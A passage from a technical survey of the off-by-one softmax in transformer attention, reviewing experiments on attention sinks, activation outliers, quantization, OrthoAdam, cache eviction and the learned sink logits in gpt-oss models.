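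Richter and Wattenhofer instead subtract the mean of the logits, divide by the standard deviation, and apply a learned scale $g$ and offset $b$. Weights can then be negative, and with $b = 0$ they sum to zero. But this doesn't give a head a way to output nothing. Lowering all the logits by the same amount or scaling them towards zero leaves the weights unchanged, and with $b = 0$ their squares always add up to $g^2 n$. They tested the method on small artificial tasks, such as finding the smallest number in a list, and looked at how reliably models learned. They didn't measure outliers or quantization.

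Miller was therefore wrong about the formula but may have been right about its use. The PyTorch option dates from 2019, three years before Dettmers and colleagues showed how badly outliers damage 8-bit language models, so its developers probably did not have that problem in mind. If people tried the option and saw no gain in accuracy, they had little reason to check the activations. The new part of the post was the prediction that adding 1 would remove outliers. Testing it required training models with and without the change and comparing their activations.

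## First tests of the off-by-one softmax

In the months after Miller's post, several people implemented the off-by-one softmax, but few published results from models trained with it. The small runs showed no clear effect on outliers. Xiao and colleagues ran the longest early test, but they wanted models to handle endless text and did not measure outliers. Their off-by-one model still depended on the first tokens of the text, apparently more than the ordinary model did.

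### Small runs and unfinished experiments

The clearest hobbyist test of Miller's prediction is Weights & Biases' *Training Tiny Llamas for Fun—and Science*, from August and September 2023. It used small versions of Meta's Llama, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, with a public script's default settings. The smaller model had 15 million parameters, with six layers of six heads, and the larger one had 110 million. The report measured the infinity norm and kurtosis of the outputs of each attention layer and feed-forward network, although the kurtosis is missing for the smaller model. It found no significant difference between the standard and off-by-one softmax.

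The larger run hardly tested the proposal, because training quickly diverged with a 1 in the denominator and the constant had to be reduced to 0.001. If a head reads 128 tokens with equal logits, it can cut its total weight to one half by lowering those logits to −4.9 when the constant is 1, but must lower them to −11.8 when the constant is 0.001. The modified model was therefore much closer to ordinary softmax than Miller intended. The divergence is hard to explain. Logits are close to zero at the start of training, so an added 1 takes less than 1% of the weight from a head that reads 128 tokens, and Xiao and colleagues trained a larger model with a constant of 1.

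Other hobbyists trained two 15-million-parameter models on about 500 million tokens of TinyStories and looked at attention weights instead of outliers. With the off-by-one softmax, some heads had lower total weights on gibberish than on simple English, so they did use the option to attend less. But the start token remained the dominant sink, and the built-in sink drew visible attention only on gibberish. The comparison was qualitative and covered only a few attention maps, but it fits the earlier argument that training does little to favor the extra key over a real token.

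Several other projects contain code but no result:

- *nanoGPT @ softmax1* set out a careful plan in advance, so that its author would not be tempted to change the experiment midway. The model was to have six layers, a residual stream of 768 coordinates and a context of 256 tokens, and to train on Reddit text. The text plans 100,000 steps and the table of settings a million. The main measure was the kurtosis of the model's parameters, which Miller had asked for but which can miss activation outliers.
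- A second project based on nanoGPT, a small public program for training GPT-style models, also planned to compare the kurtosis of the parameters. It explains the function with a few worked examples and leaves perplexity and activation kurtosis for later.
- *flash-attention-softmax-n* is a library that adds any chosen constant $n$ to the denominator. It can collect statistics on outliers during training, and it can also swap the new function into a finished model.

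Putting the off-by-one softmax into a trained model without retraining it would be a poor test of Miller's idea. Adding the same constant to all of a head's logits doesn't change the output of ordinary softmax, so training doesn't directly constrain their absolute level. The 1 added to the denominator might therefore push one head's output close to zero and have almost no effect on another's, whether or not either output is useful.

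The code that kyegomez (2023), in *Quiet Attention*, published on the day of Miller's post does not compute the off-by-one softmax at all. The repository collected 190 stars on GitHub, but it reports only speed tests. Its function subtracts the largest logit and then adds a plain 1, the mistake described in the previous section, so a head has no way to go silent. With $m$ as the largest logit, a head's total weight becomes

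$$\frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{x_j - m} \ge 1$$

The function even does the opposite of what Miller proposed. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token has $S \approx 1$ and loses half its output, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens keeps 99% of it. Training a model with this code and seeing no benefit is therefore not evidence against Miller's proposal.

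### Cache eviction as a test

Xiao and colleagues tested the off-by-one softmax by removing tokens from a model's cache. When a causal model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in this cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and a simple way to limit it is to evict the oldest tokens. Llama-2-13B failed on a long book, as described earlier, because this evicted its sink too.

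StreamingLLM, Xiao and colleagues' method, keeps the first few tokens permanently and evicts tokens from the middle. A cache written as 4+1020 holds the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The method numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the fifth token in the cache gets position five however far into the text it comes. This keeps positions within the range used in training.

A model that discards its cache at every step and recomputes the latest tokens from scratch still works well, though slowly, so the loss of old text does not cause the jump in perplexity. Recomputing makes the oldest token in the window a true first token, which can attend only to itself and can presumably serve as a new sink. With simple eviction, the oldest cached token still has the key and value it had as an ordinary token in the middle of the text.

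Eviction therefore measures how much a model depends on its first tokens, while an attention map shows how much weight they receive in normal use. If an ordinary softmax head gives 90% of its weight to a sink with a value vector of zero, removing the sink raises the total weight on the other tokens from 10% to 100%, and the head's output grows tenfold. That may be disastrous or harmless, depending on what the rest of the network does with the output.

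With the off-by-one softmax, the damage also depends on the absolute level of the logits. Suppose the exponentials are 90 for the sink token and 10 for all other tokens combined. Evicting the sink raises the others' total weight from 10/101 to 10/11, or from 0.10 to 0.91, so the added 1 gives almost no protection. If every logit were 4.6 lower, the exponentials would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the others' total weight would rise only from 0.05 to 0.09. The sink has nine times the others' weight in both cases. A model that always has the built-in sink can therefore still fail badly when a sink token is evicted.

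Eviction is an even less direct measure of outliers. A model might depend heavily on its first token without having any huge activations, since sinks can form without them. It might also need the first token for reasons unrelated to no-ops.

### Three models with 160 million parameters

Xiao and colleagues trained three models from scratch under the same conditions: one with ordinary softmax, one with the off-by-one softmax and one with a learned sink token. They call the off-by-one softmax "zero sink", after its built-in zero key and value. The third model keeps ordinary softmax but puts the same artificial token in front of every training text. Training adjusts that token's embedding, and the token passes through all the layers like any other.

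The models followed the recipe for Pythia-160M, from a family of open models built for research on training. They trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a large and varied text collection, with the batch size reduced to 256 sequences. The table gives perplexity on one book. In the learned-sink model, the first initial token is the sink token itself, whereas the off-by-one model's extra key is always present and doesn't count towards the cache:

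| Model | No initial tokens kept (0+1024) | One (1+1023) | Two (2+1022) | Four (4+1020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

Xiao and colleagues describe the off-by-one result as a "slight improvement" that still needs other initial tokens. The off-by-one model does better than the ordinary one only in the last column, by 0.2%. It is 1.2% worse with two tokens kept and 7.6% worse with one. With none, its perplexity is about a thousand times higher. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so at 29,214 the model's predictions are nearly useless.

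The comparison within each row leads to the same conclusion. Keeping one initial token instead of four raises perplexity by 0.44 points in the ordinary model and 1.89 in the off-by-one model. If heads had moved their unneeded attention to the built-in sink, the off-by-one model should have been the least sensitive to eviction, because that sink cannot be evicted. According to the paper, the method eases the attention sink problem to some extent, but on this measure it makes the problem worse. At four tokens, the figures show only that the change did no harm to normal predictions on this book.

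The collapse with no initial tokens is still hard to interpret, because models with ordinary softmax also differ enormously in this respect. Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on larger models, using 400,000 tokens from a series of books and a cache of 2,048 tokens (4,096 for Llama-2-7B):

| Model | No initial tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
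| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

Keeping no initial tokens instead of four raises perplexity about 1.5-fold for Falcon and 350-fold for Llama-2. With only one model trained per method, the gap between the ordinary model's perplexity of 27.87 and the off-by-one model's 29,214 could partly reflect differences between training runs. But Pythia-12B and the small ordinary model follow similar recipes and both get only mildly worse without initial tokens, so a thousandfold difference by chance seems unlikely. Nobody has explained why the off-by-one model failed so much more severely. Training several copies from different random initializations would show whether the failure is typical.

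The learned sink token worked as Xiao and colleagues intended. With that one token in the cache, perplexity was 18.01, and adding more initial tokens brought no gain. Perplexity rose to 1,235 without it, but this doesn't matter in practice because a program can always keep the token. The learned-sink model's training loss curve and standard benchmark scores were similar to the ordinary model's. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the ordinary model scored 45.2% and the learned-sink model 45.6%. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the off-by-one model.

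The advantage over the ordinary model is small, though. With one initial token, the ordinary model is only 2.7% worse than the learned-sink model. It reaches its best result with two, not the four mentioned in MIT Han Lab's 2025 *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. Among the larger models, only Llama-2-7B clearly benefits from more than one initial token. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink role over several tokens when their training texts have no fixed first token. Llama-2's training added a start token before the text was cut into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

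A learned token worked much better than a built-in zero. MIT Han Lab points out that a full token can interact differently with each query. Its key can align with a head's queries when the head has nothing to add, which gives the token a high logit in exactly those cases. The zero key's logit is always zero, so a head has to lower the logits of all real tokens instead. The learned token also has an ordinary position at the start of the text, where sinks form anyway. But the attention weights still sum to one, so the token's value vector has to become small for a no-op. In the attention maps, heads in all layers concentrate on the learned token, so this method makes the sink more regular instead of removing it. OpenAI later credited this line of work in the gpt-oss model card for the model's learned sink logits.

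### How much training a test needs

Sinks and outliers both develop during training, so they may not yet exist if models are compared too early. Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after effective optimization on enough data. *The curious case of the bos token*, citing Barbero and colleagues, describes the sink in Llama-style models as forming gradually over more than 10,000 steps. Massive activations can take longer. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracked them in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In early and late layers, the activations grew quickly over the first 60,000 steps and then declined.

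By this standard the hobbyist runs were probably short. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) puts one step of Pythia training at about 2 million tokens and the full 143,000 steps at about 300 billion. The second TinyStories experiment used 500 million tokens, equal to about 240 of those steps, although a small model trained on simple stories may develop faster. Xiao and colleagues trained their models for the full number of steps but with a quarter of the usual batch size, so the models trained on about 75 billion tokens, as many as Pythia uses in its first 36,000 steps. Whether they were past the peak of massive activations depends on whether steps or tokens matter more.

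BERT-base develops large outliers with only about 110 million parameters, so small size alone doesn't prevent them, despite a suggestion mentioned in the Weights & Biases write-up that the problems begin only above a billion. A small model can therefore test Miller's prediction if its ordinary version has outliers to remove. If nobody has checked the ordinary version for outliers, finding no difference is weak evidence against the off-by-one softmax. Single runs can also mislead by chance, since *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the emergence of these activations as random.

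Finding that a sink persists is more informative than finding no difference in outliers. The start token in the TinyStories model and the first tokens in the model of Xiao and colleagues stayed important even though the added 1 gave every head an alternative from the first training step. Adding 1 therefore does not automatically make real sinks unnecessary. Neither experiment measured outliers, so the results do not show whether they shrank. Kaul and colleagues later measured both sinks and outliers in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

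## Does the off-by-one softmax remove outliers?

The off-by-one softmax seems to remove one of the two kinds of outlier. In models trained by Kaul and colleagues, it nearly eliminated attention sinks and the most extreme activations at the first token. The outlier dimensions at all other tokens stayed as large as before, and Kaul and colleagues attribute those to the Adam optimizer. Other groups report that the off-by-one softmax removes almost all outliers, partly because their measurements give most weight to a few extreme values.

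### Controlled comparisons in GPT-2 and Llama-2 models

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and Llama-2 models with 130 million, on C4, a large collection of web text. They varied the softmax and the optimizer, using either Adam or their own OrthoAdam. All the models used a simplified normalization with a single learned scale for all coordinates. The activation figures below are averages over layers, and the last column gives the share of cases (one head updating one token) in which the first token gets more weight than any other:

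| Model | Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | First token dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | Standard | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 53% |
| | Off-by-one | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 968 | 2% |
| | Standard | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 433 | 42% |
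| | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 262 | 2% |
| Llama-2, 130M | Standard | Adam | 17.4 | 435 | 170.0 | 4,623 | 1,627 | 11% |
| | Off-by-one | Adam | 17.2 | 208 | 181.2 | 1,340 | 1,230 | 2% |
| | Standard | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 436 | 169.5 | 4,686 | 1,629 | 10% |
| | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 161 | 157 | 2% |
| GPT-2, 350M | Standard | Adam | 16.4 | 820 | 161.8 | 40,196 | 3,801 | 58% |
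| | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 16.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 388 | 333 | 2% |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | Standard | Adam | 13.4 | 1,657 | 351.9 | 56,798 | 7,051 | 65% |
| | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 13.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 182 | 132 | 3% |

The second row is the cleanest test of Miller's proposal because only the softmax changed. Sinks practically disappeared. The first token got the most weight in 2% of cases, which is no more than chance. The training sequences had 256 tokens, and if each position were equally likely to give the most weight to any token it can attend to, the first token would get it in about 2.4% of cases, mostly at early positions, which have few tokens to attend to. In a separate pair of GPT-2 models, the first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%.

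The first token's largest activation also fell from 7,018 to 1,134, close to the 968 at other tokens. The remaining large values are probably in the same outlier dimensions that appear throughout the text. The 60-million-parameter GPT-2 and the Llama-2 model changed in the same way. So the massive activations mostly disappeared with the sinks, as the four-step hypothesis predicts. But a head still needs an equally wide range of logits to output nothing, so the range alone doesn't seem to produce massive activations. They more likely come from making a real token's key stand out.

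The off-by-one softmax did not reduce the outlier dimensions. Kurtosis at the other tokens was 141.5 with standard softmax and 144.2 with the off-by-one version. If no-ops also caused these outliers, giving heads another way to output nothing should have shrunk them, since the heads clearly used it.

Kaul and colleagues report no run with the off-by-one softmax alone for the models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so its separate effect is known only up to 130 million. They also tested quantization only with both changes or neither. In the harshest 8-bit setting, which uses one scale per tensor for weights and for each layer's inputs and outputs, the largest model's perplexity rose from 13.44 to 45.05 without the changes and from 13.33 to 13.45 with them. The off-by-one softmax alone would probably not have achieved this, given how large the outlier dimensions remained under Adam.

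Rounding only the weights to 4 bits raised the 130-million-parameter GPT-2's perplexity to 680 without the changes and to 24.0 with them. The activations kept their full precision, so their outliers can't have caused this damage directly. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights write to the outlier dimensions, and these weights widen the rounding steps for the others. The standard Llama-2 model had even higher activation kurtosis at ordinary tokens, yet its perplexity rose only from 17.4 to 21.5, so this measure is evidently a poor guide to how well a model's weights quantize.

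### Why Adam might favor single coordinates

An outlier dimension is odd because nothing in the basic design of a transformer makes one coordinate of the residual stream special. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through learned matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model that computes almost exactly the same function. Features should therefore point in arbitrary directions and spread over many coordinates. When they line up with individual coordinates instead, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis.

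In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what breaks this symmetry. They introduced kurtosis as a test for whether some coordinates are special. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a normal distribution, so a token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3 if no coordinate is special. In their 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic, the kurtosis was far higher, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280.

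They then ruled out two suspects. Layer normalization treats coordinates individually, but a model with a single shared scale had tails at least as heavy. Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic might also favor the existing coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and trained models that way:

- With the same rotation everywhere, kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers themselves used.
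- With a different rotation at every point, the tails nearly vanished there too.

Both models predicted text as well as the original, so transformers don't need outlier dimensions aligned with coordinates. The layers seem to build these outliers jointly, which requires the layers to share the same axes. The Adam optimizer was the main remaining explanation, though Elhage and colleagues did not call this proven.

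Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the first gradient for two parameters is (10, 0.1). Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes almost only the first parameter. Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves both parameters equally far. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (7.1, 7.0). SGD still takes the same step, but Adam now moves equally far along both rotated axes, which changes only the first of the original parameters.

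This explains how Adam can treat coordinates as special, but not why a few of them grow so large. Kaul and colleagues suggest that a parameter with unusually small squared gradients gets disproportionately large steps, especially early in training, when Adam's averages are still unreliable. In their standard GPT-2, the large weights that write to outlier dimensions did have small squared gradients. But the outliers could also cause the small gradients. Normalization cancels changes along a vector's own direction, so a coordinate that already dominates the vector gets little gradient. Adam would then enlarge those small gradients, which could make the coordinate grow further.

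Replacing Adam is a more direct test. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so switching to it isn't a practical remedy. In the earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues, SGD removed the huge residual-stream values but left the sinks, which suggests that the optimizer also matters for massive activations.

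### OrthoAdam

OrthoAdam is Adam on rotated axes. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or reflection, for each parameter tensor and keeps it fixed. At every step it

1. rotates the gradient, $\bar g_t = Q g_t$;
2. updates Adam's two running averages with $\bar g_t$ and computes Adam's step from them;
3. rotates that step back with $Q^{\top}$ and applies it to the parameters.

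Adam's adjustments now act on random mixtures of parameters, so they no longer line up with the coordinates of the residual stream. The overhead was modest for the 130-million-parameter model, where training slowed from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second and memory use rose from 22.6 to 23.3 GB.

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone had roughly the opposite effect to the off-by-one softmax. It cut kurtosis at ordinary tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but kurtosis at the first token was still 446 and most of the attention sinks there remained. With OrthoAdam and the off-by-one softmax together, kurtosis was at or near 3 in the two largest models.

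Even when kurtosis falls to 3, the large component may have spread across the coordinates rather than disappeared. In the GPT-2 with 350 million parameters and 1,024 coordinates, the largest value at an ordinary token averaged 333 after both changes. The largest of 1,024 normally distributed values is typically about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 95 and a vector length of about 3,000. In the standard model, the largest coordinate alone was 3,801, so much of the original length may remain, spread over all the coordinates. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the same estimate gives a length of about 1,600, compared with at least 7,051 before, so those vectors shrank a lot. Spreading helps quantization about as much as shrinking does, because the rounding steps depend on how far the largest value stands out from the rest.

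### Are sinks and outliers unrelated?

Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate solutions. Their shorter runs with the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 complicate this. Each lasted 40,000 steps, except that the SGD runs were eight times as long:

| Softmax | Normalization scales | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
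| Standard | Per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Adam | 26.9 | 263.7 | 1,104 |
| Off-by-one | Per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Adam | 26.5 | 244.7 | 649 |
| Off-by-one | Per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Adam | 26.6 | 230.4 | 629 |
| Off-by-one | Single | Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| Off-by-one | Single | SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| Off-by-one | Single | SGD | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| Off-by-one | Single | OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
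| Standard | Single | OrthoAdam | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726 |
| Off-by-one | Per coordinate (RMSNorm) | OrthoAdam | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737 |
| Off-by-one | Per coordinate (LayerNorm) | OrthoAdam | 26.6 | 188.4 | 515 |

OrthoAdam brought kurtosis down to 3 only when combined with the off-by-one softmax and single-scale normalization. Undoing any one of the three changes raised it to at least 140. Both SGD runs used the off-by-one softmax and single-scale normalization, so they show the optimizer's effect only when both are present.

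Part of this pattern still fits the claim that the two problems are separate. The kurtosis of 323 with standard softmax, single-scale normalization and OrthoAdam probably comes from the first token, because the longer run with the same combination had a kurtosis of 446 at the first token and only 20.2 elsewhere. If so, restoring the standard softmax would bring back the sink's massive activation and have little effect on the other tokens.

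The Llama-2 results are harder to reconcile with the idea that Adam causes the outlier dimensions independently of the sinks. If it did, OrthoAdam alone should have removed them, but each change alone left kurtosis at ordinary tokens at about 170 to 180, and both together cut it to 6.9. However, five of the OrthoAdam run's six measurements are within about 2% of the standard run's. Two different optimizers would rarely agree so closely, so someone should repeat the run before drawing strong conclusions from it.

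Normalization also seems to matter more than the emphasis on Adam suggests. With per-coordinate RMSNorm scales, OrthoAdam gave a higher kurtosis than Adam, 380.9 against 230.4. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a role for outlier dimensions that would explain why the scales matter. Because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. A model can use that coordinate to control the size of the rest, then suppress the coordinate itself with a tiny scale factor. In one of their models, most scale factors were close to 1, but the one for the outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004. A single scale shared by all coordinates removes this easy way to suppress the large one.

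Experiments by Qiu and colleagues also show that Adam doesn't make outlier dimensions inevitable. They used Adam to train two-billion-parameter models with gated attention, which already weakens sinks and massive activations. Adding a small learned gate after each normalization step cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss, from 1.957 to 1.951. Clipping activations at 10 instead raised the loss to 1.960. On this account, the large component exists because of the need for rescaling, though Adam may influence which axes it follows.

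Another training recipe suggests a similar combination of causes. Su and colleagues describe Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines the Muon optimizer with single-scale normalization and a third change. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens had no extreme outliers, but Muon alone was not enough to prevent them.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes outliers in activations, weights and attention to softmax, contrary to Kaul and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Qiu and colleagues cite that paper among those finding that outliers in fixed dimensions across all tokens are not directly related to sinks. Massive activations do depend on softmax in the GPT-2 and Llama-2 experiments. But sinks don't depend on massive activations, since Sun and colleagues suppressed the activations by changing the normalization and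 the sinks remained. Calling outliers "unrelated" to sinks is therefore too strong for the first token, but roughly right for the outlier dimensions in GPT-2.

### The more positive reports

Hu and colleagues derived the off-by-one softmax from a Hopfield network, a model of memory that retrieves the stored pattern most similar to a query. They added an empty pattern for irrelevant memories, and a single retrieval step then has the same form as attention with Miller's function. They call the resulting layer OutEffHop. Luo and colleagues later used it as a baseline in their experiments with attention residuals, which add a second softmax over layers. Each cell gives the value for standard softmax and then for the off-by-one softmax in token attention:

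| Model | Kurtosis | Infinity norm | Full-precision result | W8A8 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, BERT | 419 → 26.6 | 256 → 33.6 | 6.24 → 6.21 | 7.15 → 6.30 |
| Hu and colleagues, OPT-125M | 23,342 → 21.5 | 92.8 → 13.3 | 15.97 → 15.92 | 42.0 → 16.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, vision transformer | 37.1 → 31.6 | 272 → 249 | 76.8% → 76.8% | 74.9% → 76.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 91.7 → 3.08 | 84.4 → 13.8 | 8.98 → 9.07 | 30.2 → 10.4 |
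| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 93.0 → 3.04 | 74.8 → 14.2 | 10.57 → 9.99 | 36.6 → 10.6 |
| Luo and colleagues, Phi-4 | 38.8 → 3.95 | 38.0 → 18.7 | 11.21 → 10.93 | 1,177 → 17.0 |

The results are perplexities, except for the vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet. The most impressive result is on OPT, where clipped softmax barely helped, but 8-bit quantization added only about half a point of perplexity with the off-by-one softmax.

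Hu and colleagues report smaller average reductions, 22% in kurtosis and 26% in the infinity norm. These figures match the averages over 12 comparisons, in which they added the off-by-one softmax to standard, clipped and gated attention in four models. The 12 include the combination with clipping in OPT, where kurtosis rose to about two and a half times its previous value, and a time-series model with almost no outliers to remove. The averages therefore understate the effect of the off-by-one softmax on BERT and OPT with standard attention.

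Hu and colleagues measure kurtosis differently from Kaul and colleagues. The kurtosis of a list of numbers is at most about the length of the list. The longest vector for a single token in OPT-125M has 3,072 entries, so Hu and colleagues must have pooled the activations of many tokens to get a kurtosis of 23,342.

Pooling gives massive activations a much larger influence. A rough calculation for a 256-token text in the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 illustrates this, assuming one outlier dimension at every token and ignoring all smaller values. With standard softmax, the pooled list contains one value of 7,018 and 255 values of 1,015, and its kurtosis is about 5,450. With the off-by-one softmax, the values are 1,134 and 968, and the kurtosis is about 770. The kurtosis falls by 86% and the infinity norm by 84% because the one massive activation shrinks, although the outlier dimension barely changes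 at the other 255 tokens. By these measures, the GPT-2 results would look like a clear success for the off-by-one softmax.

But the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference. In OPT, the largest remaining activation was only 13.3 and quantization did little harm, so strong outlier dimensions were probably absent. Even in the standard OPT, the largest value was just 92.8. The similarity to the earlier OPT baseline suggests that Hu and colleagues applied weight decay to the normalization scales, which may already have weakened the other source of outliers. In BERT, the infinity norm was 33.6 with either clipping or the off-by-one softmax, and 34.1 with gated attention. This suggests a source of outliers that none of these methods affects, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address outliers arising in layer normalization.

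The attention-residual experiments by Luo and colleagues test only whether the off-by-one softmax removes outliers that the conversion itself created. The original LLaMA and Qwen3 had a kurtosis of only about 3. Kaul and colleagues found a first-token kurtosis of more than 1,200 in Llama-3.1-8B, so Luo and colleagues' measure may miss the usual outliers. The off-by-one softmax removed most of the outliers that the conversion had added, although the infinity norm stayed about three times as high as in the original models. Also using it in the softmax over layers lowered W8A8 perplexity further, to 9.36 for LLaMA and 9.62 for Qwen3.

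Luo and colleagues also measured where the attention went in a version that additionally lowers the weight of layers whose heads mostly output nothing. In LLaMA, the start token's share fell from 56% to 1%, and the built-in sink received 22%. In Qwen3, the start token's share fell from 50% to 0.1%, but the built-in sink received only 0.04%. The start-token sink disappeared from Qwen3 even though its heads hardly used the built-in sink to output nothing. Both models had 500 steps of further training, so the results may be weak evidence of what heads learn from scratch.

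### Why the cache-eviction test came out differently

Xiao and colleagues found that their off-by-one model collapsed without its first tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the first token getting almost no attention. The two tests measure different things. Kaul and colleagues averaged over all heads, which can hide a few exceptions. Their GPT-2 with 130 million parameters has 144 heads, so a dominance rate of 2% leaves room for about three that always attend mainly to the first token. If later layers rely on those heads outputting almost nothing, evicting the first token could still ruin the predictions.

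It is also quite possible that the two models learned different solutions. Since training does little to favor the built-in sink over a real token, small differences in setup could determine which one heads use. Kaul and colleagues trained on 256-token sequences, while the Pythia recipe that Xiao and colleagues followed uses 2,048. With eight times as many tokens, a head has to lower all its logits by another 2.1 to keep the total attention weight on those tokens equally small, which makes the built-in sink harder to use. The models also differed in their position encodings and training text.

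Neither group ran the other's test, so it is unclear whether a few heads caused the collapse or the Pythia-style model had kept ordinary sinks throughout. Evicting the first token from the GPT-2 models, or mapping the attention of the Pythia-style model, would show which explanation is right.

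## Learned sink logits in gpt-oss and later models

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models whose parameters anyone can download. Every attention head in them has one extra learned number, the sink logit $b$, and its exponential joins the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The sink logit has no value vector, so any attention weight it takes adds nothing to the head's output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the mechanism in one sentence as a learned bias in the softmax denominator, "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", which allows a head "to pay no attention to any tokens". It cites Miller's blog post and the paper by Xiao and colleagues.

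The second credit has caused some confusion between the sink logit and the learned sink token that worked well for Xiao and colleagues. Unsloth equates the two in *Long Context gpt-oss Training*, a guide to fine-tuning the models. The token's key could match some queries better than others, whereas a sink logit is the same number for every query. The sink logit is much closer to the built-in zero key that did poorly in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, so the learned token's success is not evidence for OpenAI's version.

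### A learned threshold for each head

With $b = 0$, the formula is the off-by-one softmax. As $b$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes ordinary softmax. Any finite $b$ has the same effect as subtracting $b$ from every logit in the off-by-one softmax, so the gate identity carries over and the head's total weight is

$$\sigma(L_i - b), \qquad L_i = \log \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$$

$L_i$ combines all the logits for token $i$ into one number. The total weight on real tokens is above one half when $L_i$ is greater than $b$, so $b$ works as a soft threshold. If $L_i = 2$ and $b = 4$, the exponentials of the real tokens' logits add up to $e^2 = 7.39$, the sink contributes $e^4 = 54.60$, and the total weight on real tokens is 7.39/61.99, or about 0.12. The head takes the same weighted average of value vectors as it would with ordinary softmax, then shrinks it to about 12% of its length.

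| $L_i$ | Total weight, $b = 0$ | Total weight, $b = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

After training, $b$ is fixed, but the scaling still varies by token because $L_i$ depends on the query and all the keys it is compared with. If the next token's query matches an earlier key well enough to raise $L_i$ to 6, the same head outputs 88% of its average instead of 12%.

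*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng et al., 2026) derives the same form for an ordinary head that uses the first token as its sink. If that token's value vector is zero, the gate is $\sigma(L'_i - s_{i1})$, where $L'_i$ leaves out the first token. The threshold is the first token's logit, which changes with the query. This makes an ordinary sink more flexible in one respect, because a query can raise the threshold directly to close the gate, whereas in a gpt-oss head it can only lower the logits of the real tokens.

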